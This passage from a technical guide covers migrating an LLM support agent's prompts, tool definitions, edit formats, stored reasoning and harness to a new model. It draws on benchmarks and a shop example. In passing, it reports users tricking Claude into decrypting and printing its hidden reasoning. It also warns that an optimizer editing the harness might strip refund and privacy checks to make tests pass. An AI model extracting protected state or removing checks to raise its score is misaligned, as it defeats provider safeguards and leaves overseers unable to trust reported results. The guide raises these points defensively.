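- **structure**: the output schema, the required fields and what to write when information is missing
- **interface**: the conventions of one provider, such as role descriptions, delimiters and the chat template

They report that a prompt's meaning transfers reliably, but its structure and interface often need adapting. Their system therefore keeps the part that carries the meaning word for word and searches for better versions of the structure and interface. It rejects any candidate that produces invalid output and penalizes those whose answers vary from run to run. Most searches settled within 8 to 13 trials.

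The table gives F1 scores, which balance the share of extracted values that are correct against the share of values found. All of these prompts used text only:

| New model | Old prompt unchanged | Automatic translation | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| Nova Pro | 74.8 | 76.3 | – |
| Nova Premier | 77.5 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7 | 78.3 | – |
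| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9 | 77.5 | – |

Translation matched the experts but gained only 0.5 to 1.5 points over the unchanged prompt. The paper's larger gains came from prompts that also included product images, which gave the model new information. On the two Claude models, the translated prompt also cost about three times as much per product, 16.2 cents instead of 5.1. The saving in labor is more striking, at two days of human work per model instead of 60. But the paper gives the same 60 days for each of the five models in that comparison, so the figure looks like a rough estimate.

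The claim that a prompt's meaning moves reliably between models is plausible but not well tested here. The system never changes that part of the prompt, so the experiment couldn't show whether rewriting it would have helped. *APO-DD* provides useful independent support, since its tuned instructions moved but its tuned formats mostly did not.

The shop's prompt might contain these lines before the move:

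```
You are a world-class support agent. Think step by step.
Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery.
Never discuss one customer's order with another customer.
IMPORTANT: ALWAYS look up the order BEFORE promising a refund!!
Reply ONLY with JSON and NO code fences:
{"reply": "...", "action": "none" or "refund" or "handover"}
```

And these afterwards:

```
You answer customers of an online shop.
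Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery.
Never discuss one customer's order with another customer.
Look up the order before promising a refund.
Use "handover" when the customer asks for a person.
```

The return period and the privacy rule are the shop's policy, so they stay word for word. The request to think step by step is gone because the new model has a separate setting for how much it reasons. The JSON format moves out of the prompt and into the provider's structured output option, which enforces the schema. The rule about looking up orders was restored only after tests showed that the new model still promised refunds too early, and a plain sentence was enough. The last line was added because the new model kept trying to help customers who had asked for a person. The prompt's tool definitions need a separate check.

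### What the providers advise deleting

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish advice on adapting prompts to new models, and their 2025 guides generally advise toning down instructions written to push older models. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide gives the example of the code editor Cursor, whose prompt had urged earlier models to gather information thoroughly. GPT-5 already did this without being told, and the instruction made it search too much, so Cursor softened it. Anthropic gave similar advice for Claude Opus 4.5, which followed system prompts more closely than its predecessors. Emphatic commands once needed to make a model use a tool could now make it use the tool too often, so Anthropic recommended ordinary wording.

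In its guide to Gemini 3, Google advised developers to simplify prompts that had forced Gemini 2.5 to reason in steps, and to use the new model's thinking setting instead. It also recommended removing low temperature settings, which reduce randomness, because they could make Gemini 3 repeat itself or perform worse on hard tasks.

In each case, the old instruction made up for a weakness that the new model no longer had. The providers know their models well, but their guides describe what tends to happen and don't show whether a particular line still helps a particular application. The details also go out of date quickly, so developers should read the guide for the exact model they are moving to and use it as a list of prompt lines to test first.

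### Strip, test, restore and tune again

The evidence supports a procedure that treats the old prompt as a source of candidate rules:

1. **Strip the prompt.** Keep the task, the definitions and the company's policies. Set aside corrections of the old model's mistakes, worked examples, emphasis and formatting tricks.
2. **Test the bare version.** Run it on the new model, and run the complete old prompt on the same cases. The difference shows what the removed lines are worth.
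3. **Restore what helps.** For each rule, replay the failed conversation that led to it. If the mistake comes back, restore the rule and check that the other cases don't get worse.
4. **Tune again.** Collect the new model's remaining errors and revise the prompt by hand or with an optimizer, then score the result on cases that played no part in the tuning.

Policies stay in the prompt even if removing them doesn't change the score. A test set may contain no customer who asks about somebody else's order, but the privacy rule still has to be there when a real customer does.

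Testing every line of a long prompt separately takes time, and some lines work only in combination. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, automated the search for removable text with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a bug. It tries removing large blocks first, then smaller ones, and restores any block whose removal changes the output. On average, it removed 65% of the text of a worked example without changing the result. The share ranged from 38% for one Mistral model to 87% for a Llama model, so the stripping should be done on the new model. The experiment covered only one narrow task, and a support prompt may contain less removable text.

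Stripping the old prompt before tuning can also be a mistake. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that an optimizer given feedback only on errors can quickly overwrite instructions that the prompt depends on. Its method starts from the complete old prompt and gives the optimizer feedback on both what works and what fails. This is safer when nobody recorded why the rules were added, though it may keep lines that no longer do anything. A team with a good test set can tune from both the stripped and the complete prompt and keep the better result.

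The choice of starting prompt also affects which successor looks best. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company that has more than a dozen products built on language models and has to replace a model roughly every 12 months. The paper aims to avoid judging candidates with a poorly suited prompt. If the company tests candidates with only its old prompt, it may pick the one that behaves most like the old model and reject a better one that needed a few prompt edits.

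Tuning a prompt again costs little once the test cases exist. Faisal and colleagues paid about $42 for the models that wrote their 80 prompts, or roughly 50 cents per prompt. Each prompt also took about 1,500 calls to the small model. Prompt length can matter more in the long run, because the application sends the prompt with every request. Their method added 56 tokens on average and GEPA added 701, with nearly identical average accuracy. If two prompts score about the same on the held-back cases, the shop should use the shorter one. If the old prompt still scores clearly best, the shop should keep it unchanged.

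## Moving tool definitions, edit formats and stored reasoning

Any model that can call tools can load the same tool definitions, but the new model also has to write its calls in a format the harness can execute. Training has made each model better at some formats than others. An agent halfway through a task may also depend on reasoning that the old model's provider encrypts and the new model can't read.

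### One refund, from schema to execution

In OpenAI's format, the definition of the shop's refund tool might look like this:

```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "description": "Refund a customer. Look up the order first.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "order_number": {"type": "string"},
     "amount": {"type": "number"},
     "reason": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["order_number", "amount"],
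   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher explains how a model uses such a definition:

1. The provider's server joins the definition, the system prompt and the conversation into one long text, with special markers between the parts.
2. The model writes a marker that opens a tool call, then the tool's name and arguments such as `{"order_number": "4417", "amount": 39}`.
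3. The API recognises the marker and passes the call to the shop's harness.
4. The harness checks the arguments against the schema and runs the refund code.
5. The harness adds the result or an error message to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

In the second step, the model normally follows the schema only because it learned to in training. Many providers offer a strict mode, which blocks any token that would break the schema. The model then can't add an undefined `currency` field, but it can still refund the wrong amount.

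### What a gateway can translate

Providers use different names for the same fields. Anthropic, for example, calls a tool's input schema `input_schema` instead of `parameters`. Gateways such as LiteLLM convert these names and the message formats around them. Amazon's managed harness can change providers between turns of a conversation, according to AWS's *Models and instructions*.

OpenAI doesn't support tool calls for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol through its older Chat Completions API, so a gateway has to reach those models through the newer Responses API. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 label each message as commentary or as a final answer. If the label is lost in conversion, a remark such as "I'll look up your order" can end the agent's turn before the agent has looked anything up.

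The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how a harness connects to its tools. A program called an MCP server lists each tool's name, description and schema, and any harness that supports the standard can fetch the list and call the tools. If the shop put its five tools behind such a server, it could change its harness or provider without rewriting the connections. *LLM Provider Lock-in* describes MCP as one step towards portability, but attributes most of the difficulty to how models behave. The new model may respond differently to the same tool descriptions.

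Models differ in when they call tools. In *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, researchers at Amazon report that telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls stopped them from reasoning too long without checking anything. Gemini and Grok models often treated the number as a target and made empty calls to reach it. Telling those models to use tools as much as possible worked instead.

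Models also differ in how often they get a tool call wrong and how well they recover. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor tracks a normal error rate for each pair of tool and model. A failed call stays in the context, where it wastes tokens and can make the model's later decisions worse.

### Why a newer model can be worse with an old tool

Developers train models to use tools partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks in a harness, and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model becomes skilled with those particular tools. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes a file-editing tool that developers can use without supplying a schema, because the GPT models that support it can already produce the format.

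Ronacher found that this kind of training may have a drawback. The open-source coding agent Pi has an edit tool that takes a list of changes, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 usually filled in both correctly but sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` or `in_file`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models didn't do this. In one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the conversation halved the failure rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures.

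Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code, its own coding agent, or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has one optional field, and Claude Code silently discards fields it doesn't recognise, so a model trained there could add a stray field and still be rewarded. This is a guess, because outsiders can't see the training, and Ronacher needed one user's transcripts to reproduce the fault. Whatever the cause, an upgrade within the same model family can break a tool that worked before, so the shop should test its tools even when it stays with the same provider.

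### The same edit in two formats

File editing is the best-studied case, because coding agents do it constantly and there are several ways to describe a change. Suppose such an agent has to lower the shop's automatic refund limit from 100 to 50 euros. As a patch, the call would contain:

```
type: update_file
path: refunds.py
diff:
@@ def can_refund(amount):
-    return amount <= 100
+    return amount <= 50
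```

As a search-and-replace call, it would contain:

```
file_path:  refunds.py
old_string: "    return amount <= 100"
new_string: "    return amount <= 50"
```

A patch has its own syntax, with a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add. Search and replace is simpler, but the model has to copy the old text exactly, including the spaces. If the same line appears twice in the file, the harness can't determine which one to change. Amazon's researchers recommend that the harness request more surrounding text from the model instead of picking a match arbitrarily, and that it show the model what changed after every edit.

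According to Heule and Katz, OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches, and Anthropic trains its models to edit with search and replace. Either kind of model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one uses extra reasoning tokens and leads to more mistakes. Heule and Katz give no figures for the effect. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. Amazon's researchers also found that GPT models did worse without their preferred patch format. Willison (2026) asked whether independent harnesses now need a separate edit tool for each family of models. Cursor's practice suggests that they do, at least to get the best results from each model.

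### Sixteen models and three edit formats

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) measured how well models repair code with different edit tools. Bölük introduced small bugs, such as a reversed condition or a missing check, into files from React, a widely used JavaScript library. Sixteen models tried to repair 180 of these files, three times each, with three edit tools: OpenAI's patch format, search and replace, and hashline, which Bölük invented. Hashline puts a short code before every line so that the model can refer to a line without copying it.

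Patch was the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4 failed to produce a usable patch 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7 failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 repaired 6.7% of the files with patches and 68.3% with hashline, so its low score with patches had almost nothing to do with its ability to find the bug. Hashline also cut Grok 4 Fast's output by 61%, because the model no longer got stuck retrying. The experiment cost about $300.

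The jump from 6.7% to 68.3% shows how much an unsuitable format can lower a model's score, but it provides little evidence about whether hashline is better than search and replace. Bölük reports that hashline matched or beat search and replace for most models, with a gain of 5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The test counted a repair as correct only if it restored the original file, so some valid repairs may have counted as failures.

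A smaller test by nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, compared these two formats on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. These are the average success rates of the three models:

| Language | Search and replace | Hashline |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 83% | 68% |
| TypeScript | 80% | 80% |
| Rust | 75% | 78% |

Each figure covers only 60 attempts, so the small difference in Rust could easily be chance. Hashline did worse in Python for all three models. nwyin concludes that the edit format is not the main limit on current models, which seems fair for these two formats. But nwyin didn't test patches, where Bölük found the large failures. Together the experiments support avoiding a format that a model hasn't learned, but not switching every model to hashline.

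nwyin also examined 20 failed edits. In about 11 of them, the model had invented the text it wanted to replace, and in about eight it had copied line numbers into that text. Only one failed because of a stray space. A more tolerant search would have rescued very few of these edits, but a harness can prevent the copied line numbers by not displaying them. Amazon's researchers found that hiding line numbers helped Grok, although most other models did better with them.

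### State that only the provider can read

A conversation with a modern agent contains more than visible messages. Reasoning models write private notes before they answer, and providers return these in encrypted form so that the harness can send them back on the next turn. Providers may also summarize long conversations and keep temporary caches:

| State | What it contains | Effect of changing provider |
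|---|---|---|
| Encrypted reasoning | The model's private reasoning from earlier turns | The new model works without it |
| Compaction item | An encrypted summary of a long conversation | The new model needs the original messages or a readable summary |
| Prompt cache | Stored computation for text already processed | The first turn is slower and costs more |

Even switching between models from the same provider can lose the stored reasoning. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within a family, so GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna share a format with each other but not with GPT-5.5. The API also removes the reasoning when a user moves to a less capable model in the same family. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's thinking. The API omits it without returning an error, and Fable can read it again if the user switches back.

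Both companies say they set these limits to stop others from training models on the hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's help article on preserved thinking, some users had edited earlier messages to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the API now returns an error by default if the system prompt, the tools or any message before a thinking block has changed. For new accounts, this also applies to several other recent models. Replacing an edit tool mid-session can therefore trigger the error, so it is safer to make such changes between sessions.

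A compaction item, which OpenAI produces when a conversation grows too long, can cause greater losses. OpenAI's compaction guide suggests dropping everything before the latest item to keep requests small. A harness that does this without saving the messages elsewhere is left with a history only OpenAI's models can use. Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway* confirms that a gateway can't help, since Vercel's returns an error if a user requests compaction by another provider's model. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted item for Grok.

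Cached prompts matter much less. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* gives their lifetime as five minutes or one hour, so they would soon have expired anyway.

### Whether hidden state locks customers in

*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, published by Mozilla.ai, argues that this hidden state ties customers to a provider more deeply than prompts or weights do. Mozilla.ai has an interest in the argument because it is building Otari, an open-source alternative for managing models and agents. The central technical point is correct for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers can move the visible conversation to another provider but not the private reasoning behind it.

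Keeping that reasoning can raise an agent's score and lower its cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested an agent on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules it had to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort when it had only the visible notes it chose to keep, and the test cost about $26,000. With encrypted reasoning and compaction, it scored 98.6% for about $17,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced a sixth as much output.

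These figures are closer to measuring what a customer would lose by never using hidden state, which they might consider in order to stay portable. They don't measure the loss from switching models. In OpenAI's experiment, the weaker setup discarded the reasoning after every action, whereas a user who switches loses it once. The new model then builds up its own reasoning, and its provider probably offers similar features.

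The lock-in affects a session in progress much more than the organisation as a whole. An agent that has spent days on a large program could lose a good deal of reasoning in a move, while a ten-minute support conversation leaves none worth moving. The risk is also greater when the provider's servers hold the only copy of the conversation or of the agent's long-term memory. Mozilla.ai advises treating provider-held state as a temporary optimization and keeping the authoritative record elsewhere, which is sensible whether or not a team uses its product.

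### Porting the tools and the open sessions

The shop can start by translating its five schemas, through a gateway or by hand, and turning on strict mode where the new provider supports it. Anthropic limits the complexity of strict schemas, so a large definition may need simplifying.

Next, the shop replays recorded tool calls. For each one, it gives the new model the conversation up to that point and compares the model's choice of tool and arguments with the old model's. The harness should return the recorded result instead of running the tool, so that the test doesn't issue real refunds. The replay has to include long conversations, because Ronacher's fault never appeared in a fresh, single-turn request.

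A difference isn't always an error, because the old model also made mistakes. The real errors are easier to fix once the shop has sorted them by type:

| Error in the replay | What to try |
|---|---|
| Invented or missing fields | Use strict mode or a flatter schema |
| A refund before the order lookup | Clarify the tool description, and enforce the order in the harness |
| A valid call with the wrong amount | State the currency and unit in the schema |
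| A call to a tool that no longer exists | Remove old tool names from the prompt |
| The same failed call again and again | Write an error message that explains what to change |
| A timeout or provider outage | Repeat the test before blaming the model |

Cursor sorts errors in a similar way and treats any error it can't classify as a bug in the harness. Old tool names are easy to miss because they can also appear in instructions that users wrote. In the forum thread *Core cursor tools list available to different models HIGHLY inconsistent*, a Cursor user complained that instructions naming particular tools didn't work across models.

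If the agent edits files, the team should then swap the edit tool. The obvious format to start with is patches for OpenAI's models and search and replace for Anthropic's. For other models, it makes sense to start with search and replace and compare it with one alternative on the team's own code. Splitting a large tool may also help. Amazon's researchers found that Grok 4.20 made fewer incorrect calls when viewing and editing were separate tools.

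Open sessions come last. The simplest solution is to let them finish on the old model and start only new ones on its successor. If the old model has to stop immediately, the harness can start a fresh session from a plain-text record:

```
Request: refund for a damaged lamp, order 4417
Checked: delivered 2 December, price 39 euros
Already done: customer sent a photo; NO refund issued yet
Promised: an answer by Friday
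Next step: check the photo, then decide on the refund
```

The line about completed actions is the most important, because a model that has no record of an earlier refund might issue a second one. The harness should fill in that line from its own logs. The old model can write the rest while it is still available, but Heule and Katz warn that a summary can lose important details in a complex task, so the new agent should also be able to search the full visible history. OpenAI keeps conversation objects beyond its usual 30 days, so a shop that relied on them can still download the messages before it closes its account.

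## Moving an agent harness

After the shop gets its tools working with the new model, it still has to move the rest of its harness, which is the code that controls when the model plans, what it sees at each step and when it must stop. This code runs with any model, but whether each part still helps depends on why the shop added it.

### Parts that may fit only one model

A planning step makes the model write a plan before it acts. This helps a model that calls tools too soon, but mostly adds delay for one that already plans in its private reasoning. Context trimming summarizes or deletes old messages, and the best time to trim depends on how well the model handles long conversations.

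Some retries and output checks make up for a particular model's mistakes, such as asking for a reply again because it wasn't valid JSON, or stripping stray formatting from it. These are useful only with a model that makes those mistakes. Other retries and checks are useful with any model, such as repeating an order lookup after a database timeout, or blocking large refunds to enforce company policy.

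Stopping rules are easy to get wrong when you move a harness to another model, because models differ greatly in how many steps they take. In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two models in the same harness on the same professional tasks. GLM-5 averaged 20 steps per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 64. A limit of 40 steps would rarely affect GLM-5, but it would stop Gemini partway through many tasks.

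### How automatic optimization works

Engineers usually tune these parts by reading failed runs and changing the code. Automatic harness optimization gives this job to a language model, while the weights of the agent's own model stay fixed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the agent on a small batch of training tasks and save the traces, which record every message and tool call.
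2. Give the traces and the harness code to an editing model, which looks for the cause of each failure and writes a patch.
3. Run the patched harness on the same batch. If the score rises, run it on a separate development set as well.
4. Record which tasks the patch fixed and which it broke, and use this history to put together the next version.
5. When the budget runs out, keep the version with the best development score and test it on unseen tasks.

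Suppose the shop's agent tells customers that their orders don't exist whenever the order database times out. The editing model might add a retry. If the agent also tends to forget the return period, the editing model might add a reminder just before each refund. The retry would help any model, but the reminder would help only a model that also tends to forget the return period.

Most patches don't do what the editing model expects. Wang and colleagues, who developed the VERSE optimizer, examined 18 optimization runs. Only one in ten of the failing tasks that a patch was supposed to fix passed in the next round. On separate validation tasks, the patches fixed 148 and broke 134. Those counts exclude the half of all changes in result that disappeared when the group reran the task.

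An optimizer depends heavily on its rule for choosing which patches to keep. When Park and colleagues removed the development test and the record of past lessons, the finished harness scored 50.6% on a test of assistant tasks, lower than the 53.0% of the harness they started from. The full method reached 62.0%.

Every failure in this procedure comes from one model, so the harness gradually adapts to that model, just as a tuned prompt does. Optimizers mostly guard against overfitting to tasks, not to the model. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reject any edit that mentions a particular task, test or file, and ask whether the edit would help with a software library the agent has never seen. An edit can pass this check and still address a behavior specific to GPT-5.4.

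### Four encouraging results

Even so, four groups found that a harness optimized for one model helped other models without further changes. The gains below are in percentage points over the harness each group started from.

| Optimizer | Original model | Gain there | New model | Gain there | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.4 | Six others | 3.8 to 23.3 | 18 command-line tasks |
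| HarnessCompass | GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 | 450 software bugs |
| AutoSaddler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 | Assistant tasks on a simulated phone |
| Harness² | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.1 to 7.4, depending on search effort | GLM-5 | 17.3 | 40 coding tasks |
| Harness² | Gemini 3.5 Flash | As above | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.6 | The same 40 tasks |
| Harness² | Gemini 3.5 Flash | As above | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | The same 40 tasks |

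MemoHarness has the widest range of new models but the smallest test, with only 18 tasks. The published average gain of 9.8 points includes the original model. The six new models alone gained an average of 10.0 points, or 7.4 without GLM-5, which gained far more than the rest. Each task is worth 5.6 points, so the average gain is fewer than two extra tasks per model. All six improved, which would be unlikely if the harness had no effect, but the size of each gain is very uncertain.

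A model's overall score is evidently a poor predictor of how much a borrowed harness will help it. GPT-4.1 and GLM-5 both solved 50.0% of the tasks before the move, but GPT-4.1 gained 3.8 points and GLM-5 gained 23.3. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 gained little because stronger models leave less room for improvement, which doesn't fit the two models' equal starting scores.

HarnessCompass offers the most reliable of these results because its test is much larger. Sonnet rose from 70.0% to 73.8% on the full set of 500 bugs, but Zhang and colleagues used 50 of those bugs to develop the harness. On the other 450, Sonnet rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, or about 15 more bugs solved. That gain is less than half of GPT-5.4's, although Sonnet also had fewer unsolved bugs to begin with.

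AutoSaddler's harness raised Haiku 4.5's score from 30.0% to 35.6%. Opus and Haiku come from the same developer and may behave similarly, so this result is weaker evidence about moving a harness to another company's model.

The large gain for GLM-5 in *Harness²* calls for more caution, because Xu and colleagues refine a separate harness for each test task. Their system first runs the task several times, and the editing model is instructed to add verified facts about the task's files to the harness. In a staffing task, for example, the harness may record which job title in one file matches which title in another. GLM-5 could therefore receive a harness that already contains some of the hardest facts, established during Gemini's runs. This shows that one model can use another's notes on a task, but it is much weaker evidence about a support harness that has to handle new conversations.

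### Ten harnesses that mostly stopped helping

The largest published comparison, by Wang and colleagues in October 2026, had a much less favorable result. Ten harnesses that various optimizers had produced for a small model made almost no difference on average when run unchanged on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The test used 108 software bugs, with three runs of each harness.

DeepSeek solved 28.1% of the bugs with the minimal starting harness. Eight of the ten moved harnesses did worse, and the average was 26.5%. Qwen started at 13.9%. One harness raised its score to 21.0%, but most of the others changed it by less than three points.

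These harnesses had smaller gains to begin with than the four in the previous table. They had gained only about three points on average on their original model, compared with eight or nine for MemoHarness, HarnessCompass and AutoSaddler. An average gain near zero on the new models therefore means a loss of about three points, which is similar to the variation between repeated tests of one harness. The result is good evidence that a small gain may vanish in a move, but it doesn't rule out that a larger one would partly survive.

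The number of harnesses matters too. Each favorable study reports transferring harnesses from its own method, while Wang and colleagues report on ten harnesses from several methods. If they had published only the one that raised Qwen from 13.9% to 21.0%, their paper would have looked like another report of successful transfer.

They compared all 108 of Qwen's traces to find out why that harness worked. With the starting harness, Qwen edited files by writing the new text inside a shell command, where a misplaced quotation mark can break the command. The moved harness had an editing tool that takes the text as an ordinary argument. Qwen used this tool on every task and solved eight that had failed before, and shell quoting had caused all eight failures.

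VERSE's own harness, which contained fixes for the small model's particular behavior, scored 12.7% on Qwen, slightly below the starting harness. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixes carry over to other models when they address errors common to many models rather than one model's quirks.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on eight tasks and one harness. That harness also reminded the agent to edit files and run tests, and corrected two common faults in the environment, so the editing tool may not account for the whole gain. The other results fit the explanation. On DeepSeek, which handles basic tools better, the same harness gained only 0.9 points. In a second experiment with command-line tasks, where agents don't pass edits through shell quoting, no harness produced a similar gain. The ten harnesses in that experiment averaged 1.8 points below the starting harness on Qwen.

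Someone moving a harness needs to know whether the new model makes the error that each part corrects. Even an error common to many models may be absent from the new one. Running the new model in a minimal harness and reading its failures will show this more reliably than guessing from a benchmark score.

A change of task can hurt performance more than a change of model. When Wang and colleagues moved ten bug-fixing harnesses to command-line tasks and kept the original small model, all ten scored below that test's starting harness, by 5.1 points on average. Harnesses moved from command-line tasks to bug fixing gained 1.2 points on average. If the shop also plans to give its agent a new job, it should make that change separately so it can tell which change caused a problem.

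### Compared with a harness made for the new model

Huang, Zhang, and Park and colleagues each compare the moved harness only with a starting harness, so their results don't show what share of the possible gain the moved harness kept.

*Harness²* reports its transfer gains in the same way, but its other results allow a rough comparison for GLM-5. With the harness moved from Gemini, GLM-5 scored 75.8% on the coding tasks, up from 58.5%. With its own refined harness, it scored 77.1% after one round of editing and 81.9% after a larger search. The moved harness therefore gave about 93% of the gain from one round of editing and 74% of the gain from the larger search. An ordinary harness would probably keep less of the gain, because these harnesses may contain facts about the test tasks.

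Chao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their video harnesses, listed in the first section's table, kept little or none of the possible gain when moved between models. A harness they adapted jointly to three models was more promising. A team that expects to change models often could try something similar by testing each proposed edit on two models and keeping the edits that help both.

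Remaking a harness for the new model doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Wang and colleagues also restarted from the minimal harness and ran two rounds of optimization on each new model. Three of the four resulting harnesses scored below the minimal one. The fourth raised Qwen's score from 13.9% to 17.9%.

Starting from a moved harness worked somewhat better:

| Accuracy after two rounds on the new model | Qwen3-Coder-480B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
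|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness, no optimization | 13.9 | 28.1 |
| Simpler optimizer, from the minimal harness | 17.9 | 24.4 |
| Simpler optimizer, from its moved harness | 15.4 | 26.2 |
| VERSE, from the minimal harness | 12.7 | 23.2 |
| VERSE, from its moved harness | 18.8 | 27.2 |

The moved harness was the better starting point in three of the four matched comparisons. Wang and colleagues emphasize the larger advantage they found when comparing the best result from a moved harness with the best from a fresh start on a minimal one. But they had ten moved harnesses and only two fresh starts on each model, so the best moved harness was likely to come out ahead anyway.

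Some harnesses improved a lot after a poor start. One from the optimizer HarnessX scored below the minimal harness when first moved to DeepSeek, but rose from 24.7% to 33.3% after one round of editing. The OLMo experiments showed that copied fine-tunes can also recover from a poor start. Further rounds of editing can undo the gains. Another harness rose from 12.0% to 18.5% on Qwen in its first round but fell to 9.9% in its second, so a team should save every version and use a validation set to choose among them.

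### When the model was trained with its harness

Moving may be harder still if the developer developed the model and the harness together, revising the harness to suit the model and training the model on runs recorded in that harness. As with edit tools, the model can pick up habits that don't suit another harness, such as stopping at a signal that only its own harness sends.

Suppose a jointly trained coding model solves 40% of a set of bugs in its own harness and only 30% in another company's. Joint training may not explain the whole gap, because the first harness might be better for any model. To separate the two causes, one would also have to run the model from before joint training in both harnesses. If that earlier version scored four points higher in the first harness, joint training would account for only the other six points.

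Commercial models may have similar ties to their developers' harnesses. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72.2% of 18 command-line tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and between 36% and 56% in three others. This is weak evidence because the test is small and the harnesses are complete products that differ in many ways. Models running in another company's harness can show smaller differences. On the coding and office tasks in *Harness²*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about two points higher in Codex than in the open-source harness OpenCode, and GLM-5 scored almost the same in both. On legal tasks, however, Gemini's scores differed by eight points.

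This matters for the shop if it trained its old fine-tune on conversations from its own agent. That fine-tune depends on both the harness and the base model, so changing either may weaken it. It would be sensible for the shop to finish adapting the harness to the new base model first, then record new runs and train on those. If it trains first and rewrites the harness afterwards, it may have to train twice.

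### Keep, test or drop

Since some parts of a harness move well and others don't, the shop should judge them separately:

1. **Divide the harness into parts that can be switched off.** A single function that trims the context and repairs the output has to be split first.
2. **Write down which failure each part prevents.** The notes saved before the old model's shutdown are the best source. Old traces can help where no notes exist.
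3. **Sort the parts by the origin of that failure.** Keep those that enforce company policy or handle faults outside the model. Test those that correct the old model's habits. Plan to drop those whose job the new model or its API already does.
4. **Score two versions on the new model.** One is the complete old harness, and the other contains only the parts marked "keep". Run every case several times.
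5. **Add the parts marked "test" to the smaller version, one at a time.** Leave a part in if it fixes more cases than it breaks, and check in the traces that it did so for the expected reason.
6. **Correct the failures that remain.** Edit the best version by hand or with an optimizer, and score the result on cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

Six parts of the shop's harness might be sorted like this:

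| Part | Failure it prevents | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Block refunds above a set limit | An expensive mistake by any model | Keep |
| Retry an order lookup after a timeout | A temporary database fault | Keep |
| Ask for a written plan before the first tool call | The old model acted before reading the whole request | Test |
| Summarize the conversation after 20 messages | The old model lost track of long conversations | Test |
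| End the run after 12 tool calls | The old model repeated failed calls | Test other limits |
| Strip code fences from JSON replies | The old model added them | Drop, because the new API enforces the format |

The limit of 12 tool calls reflects the old model's habits, but some limit has to stay so that a faulty run can't go on forever. During the test, the shop can set a generous limit and count the calls the new model makes in successful conversations. If nearly all of them finish within 18 calls, a limit of 25 would leave some room.

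Suppose the smaller version solves 85% of the test cases and the full old harness solves 82%, so something in the old harness is now lowering the score. Adding the planning step back leaves the score at 85% but makes replies slower, so the shop drops it. Adding the summary back lowers the score to 81%, and the traces show that it removes order numbers the new model would have used. The shop could then drop the summary too, or let it start only after 60 messages and test it again.

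Testing parts one at a time can miss combinations that work only together. In *Harness²*, Xu and colleagues removed groups of components from a finished harness. Removing its on-demand instructions lowered its score by 5.3 points, removing its scripts by 3.7, and removing its permanent prompts by 1.5. These losses add up to 10.5 points, but the complete harness had gained only 8.4, so the components must partly depend on each other. Three uncertain parts have only eight possible combinations, so the shop could test them all. With 100 cases and three runs of each, that takes 2,400 conversations. Ten uncertain parts would have 1,024 combinations, so testing one part at a time would be the only practical way.

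Agents vary so much between runs that a single result needs checking. Wang and colleagues count a task as fixed only if the agent passes it twice. They also found that optimizers often tested a patch only on tasks that were already failing, which can't show whether the patch breaks tasks that used to pass. Each time the shop adds a part to the harness, its tests should include conversations that the new model already handles well.

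If the shop uses an optimizer for the last step, the model editing the harness doesn't need to be stronger than the one running the agent. All five models that Xu and colleagues tested as both editor and agent, from GLM-5 to Claude Opus 5, improved with harnesses they had edited themselves. But the shop has to keep the optimizer from editing its refund limit and privacy checks, just as Park and colleagues deny their editing model access to the code that grades the agent. Otherwise, the optimizer might remove a check if that makes more test conversations succeed.

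## Testing the moved system before it goes live

After moving its fine-tune, prompt, tools and harness, the shop has to test them together, since parts that passed their own tests can still interfere with each other. The new system can match or beat the old one's overall score, which most teams check first, and still fail many customers the old one served well.

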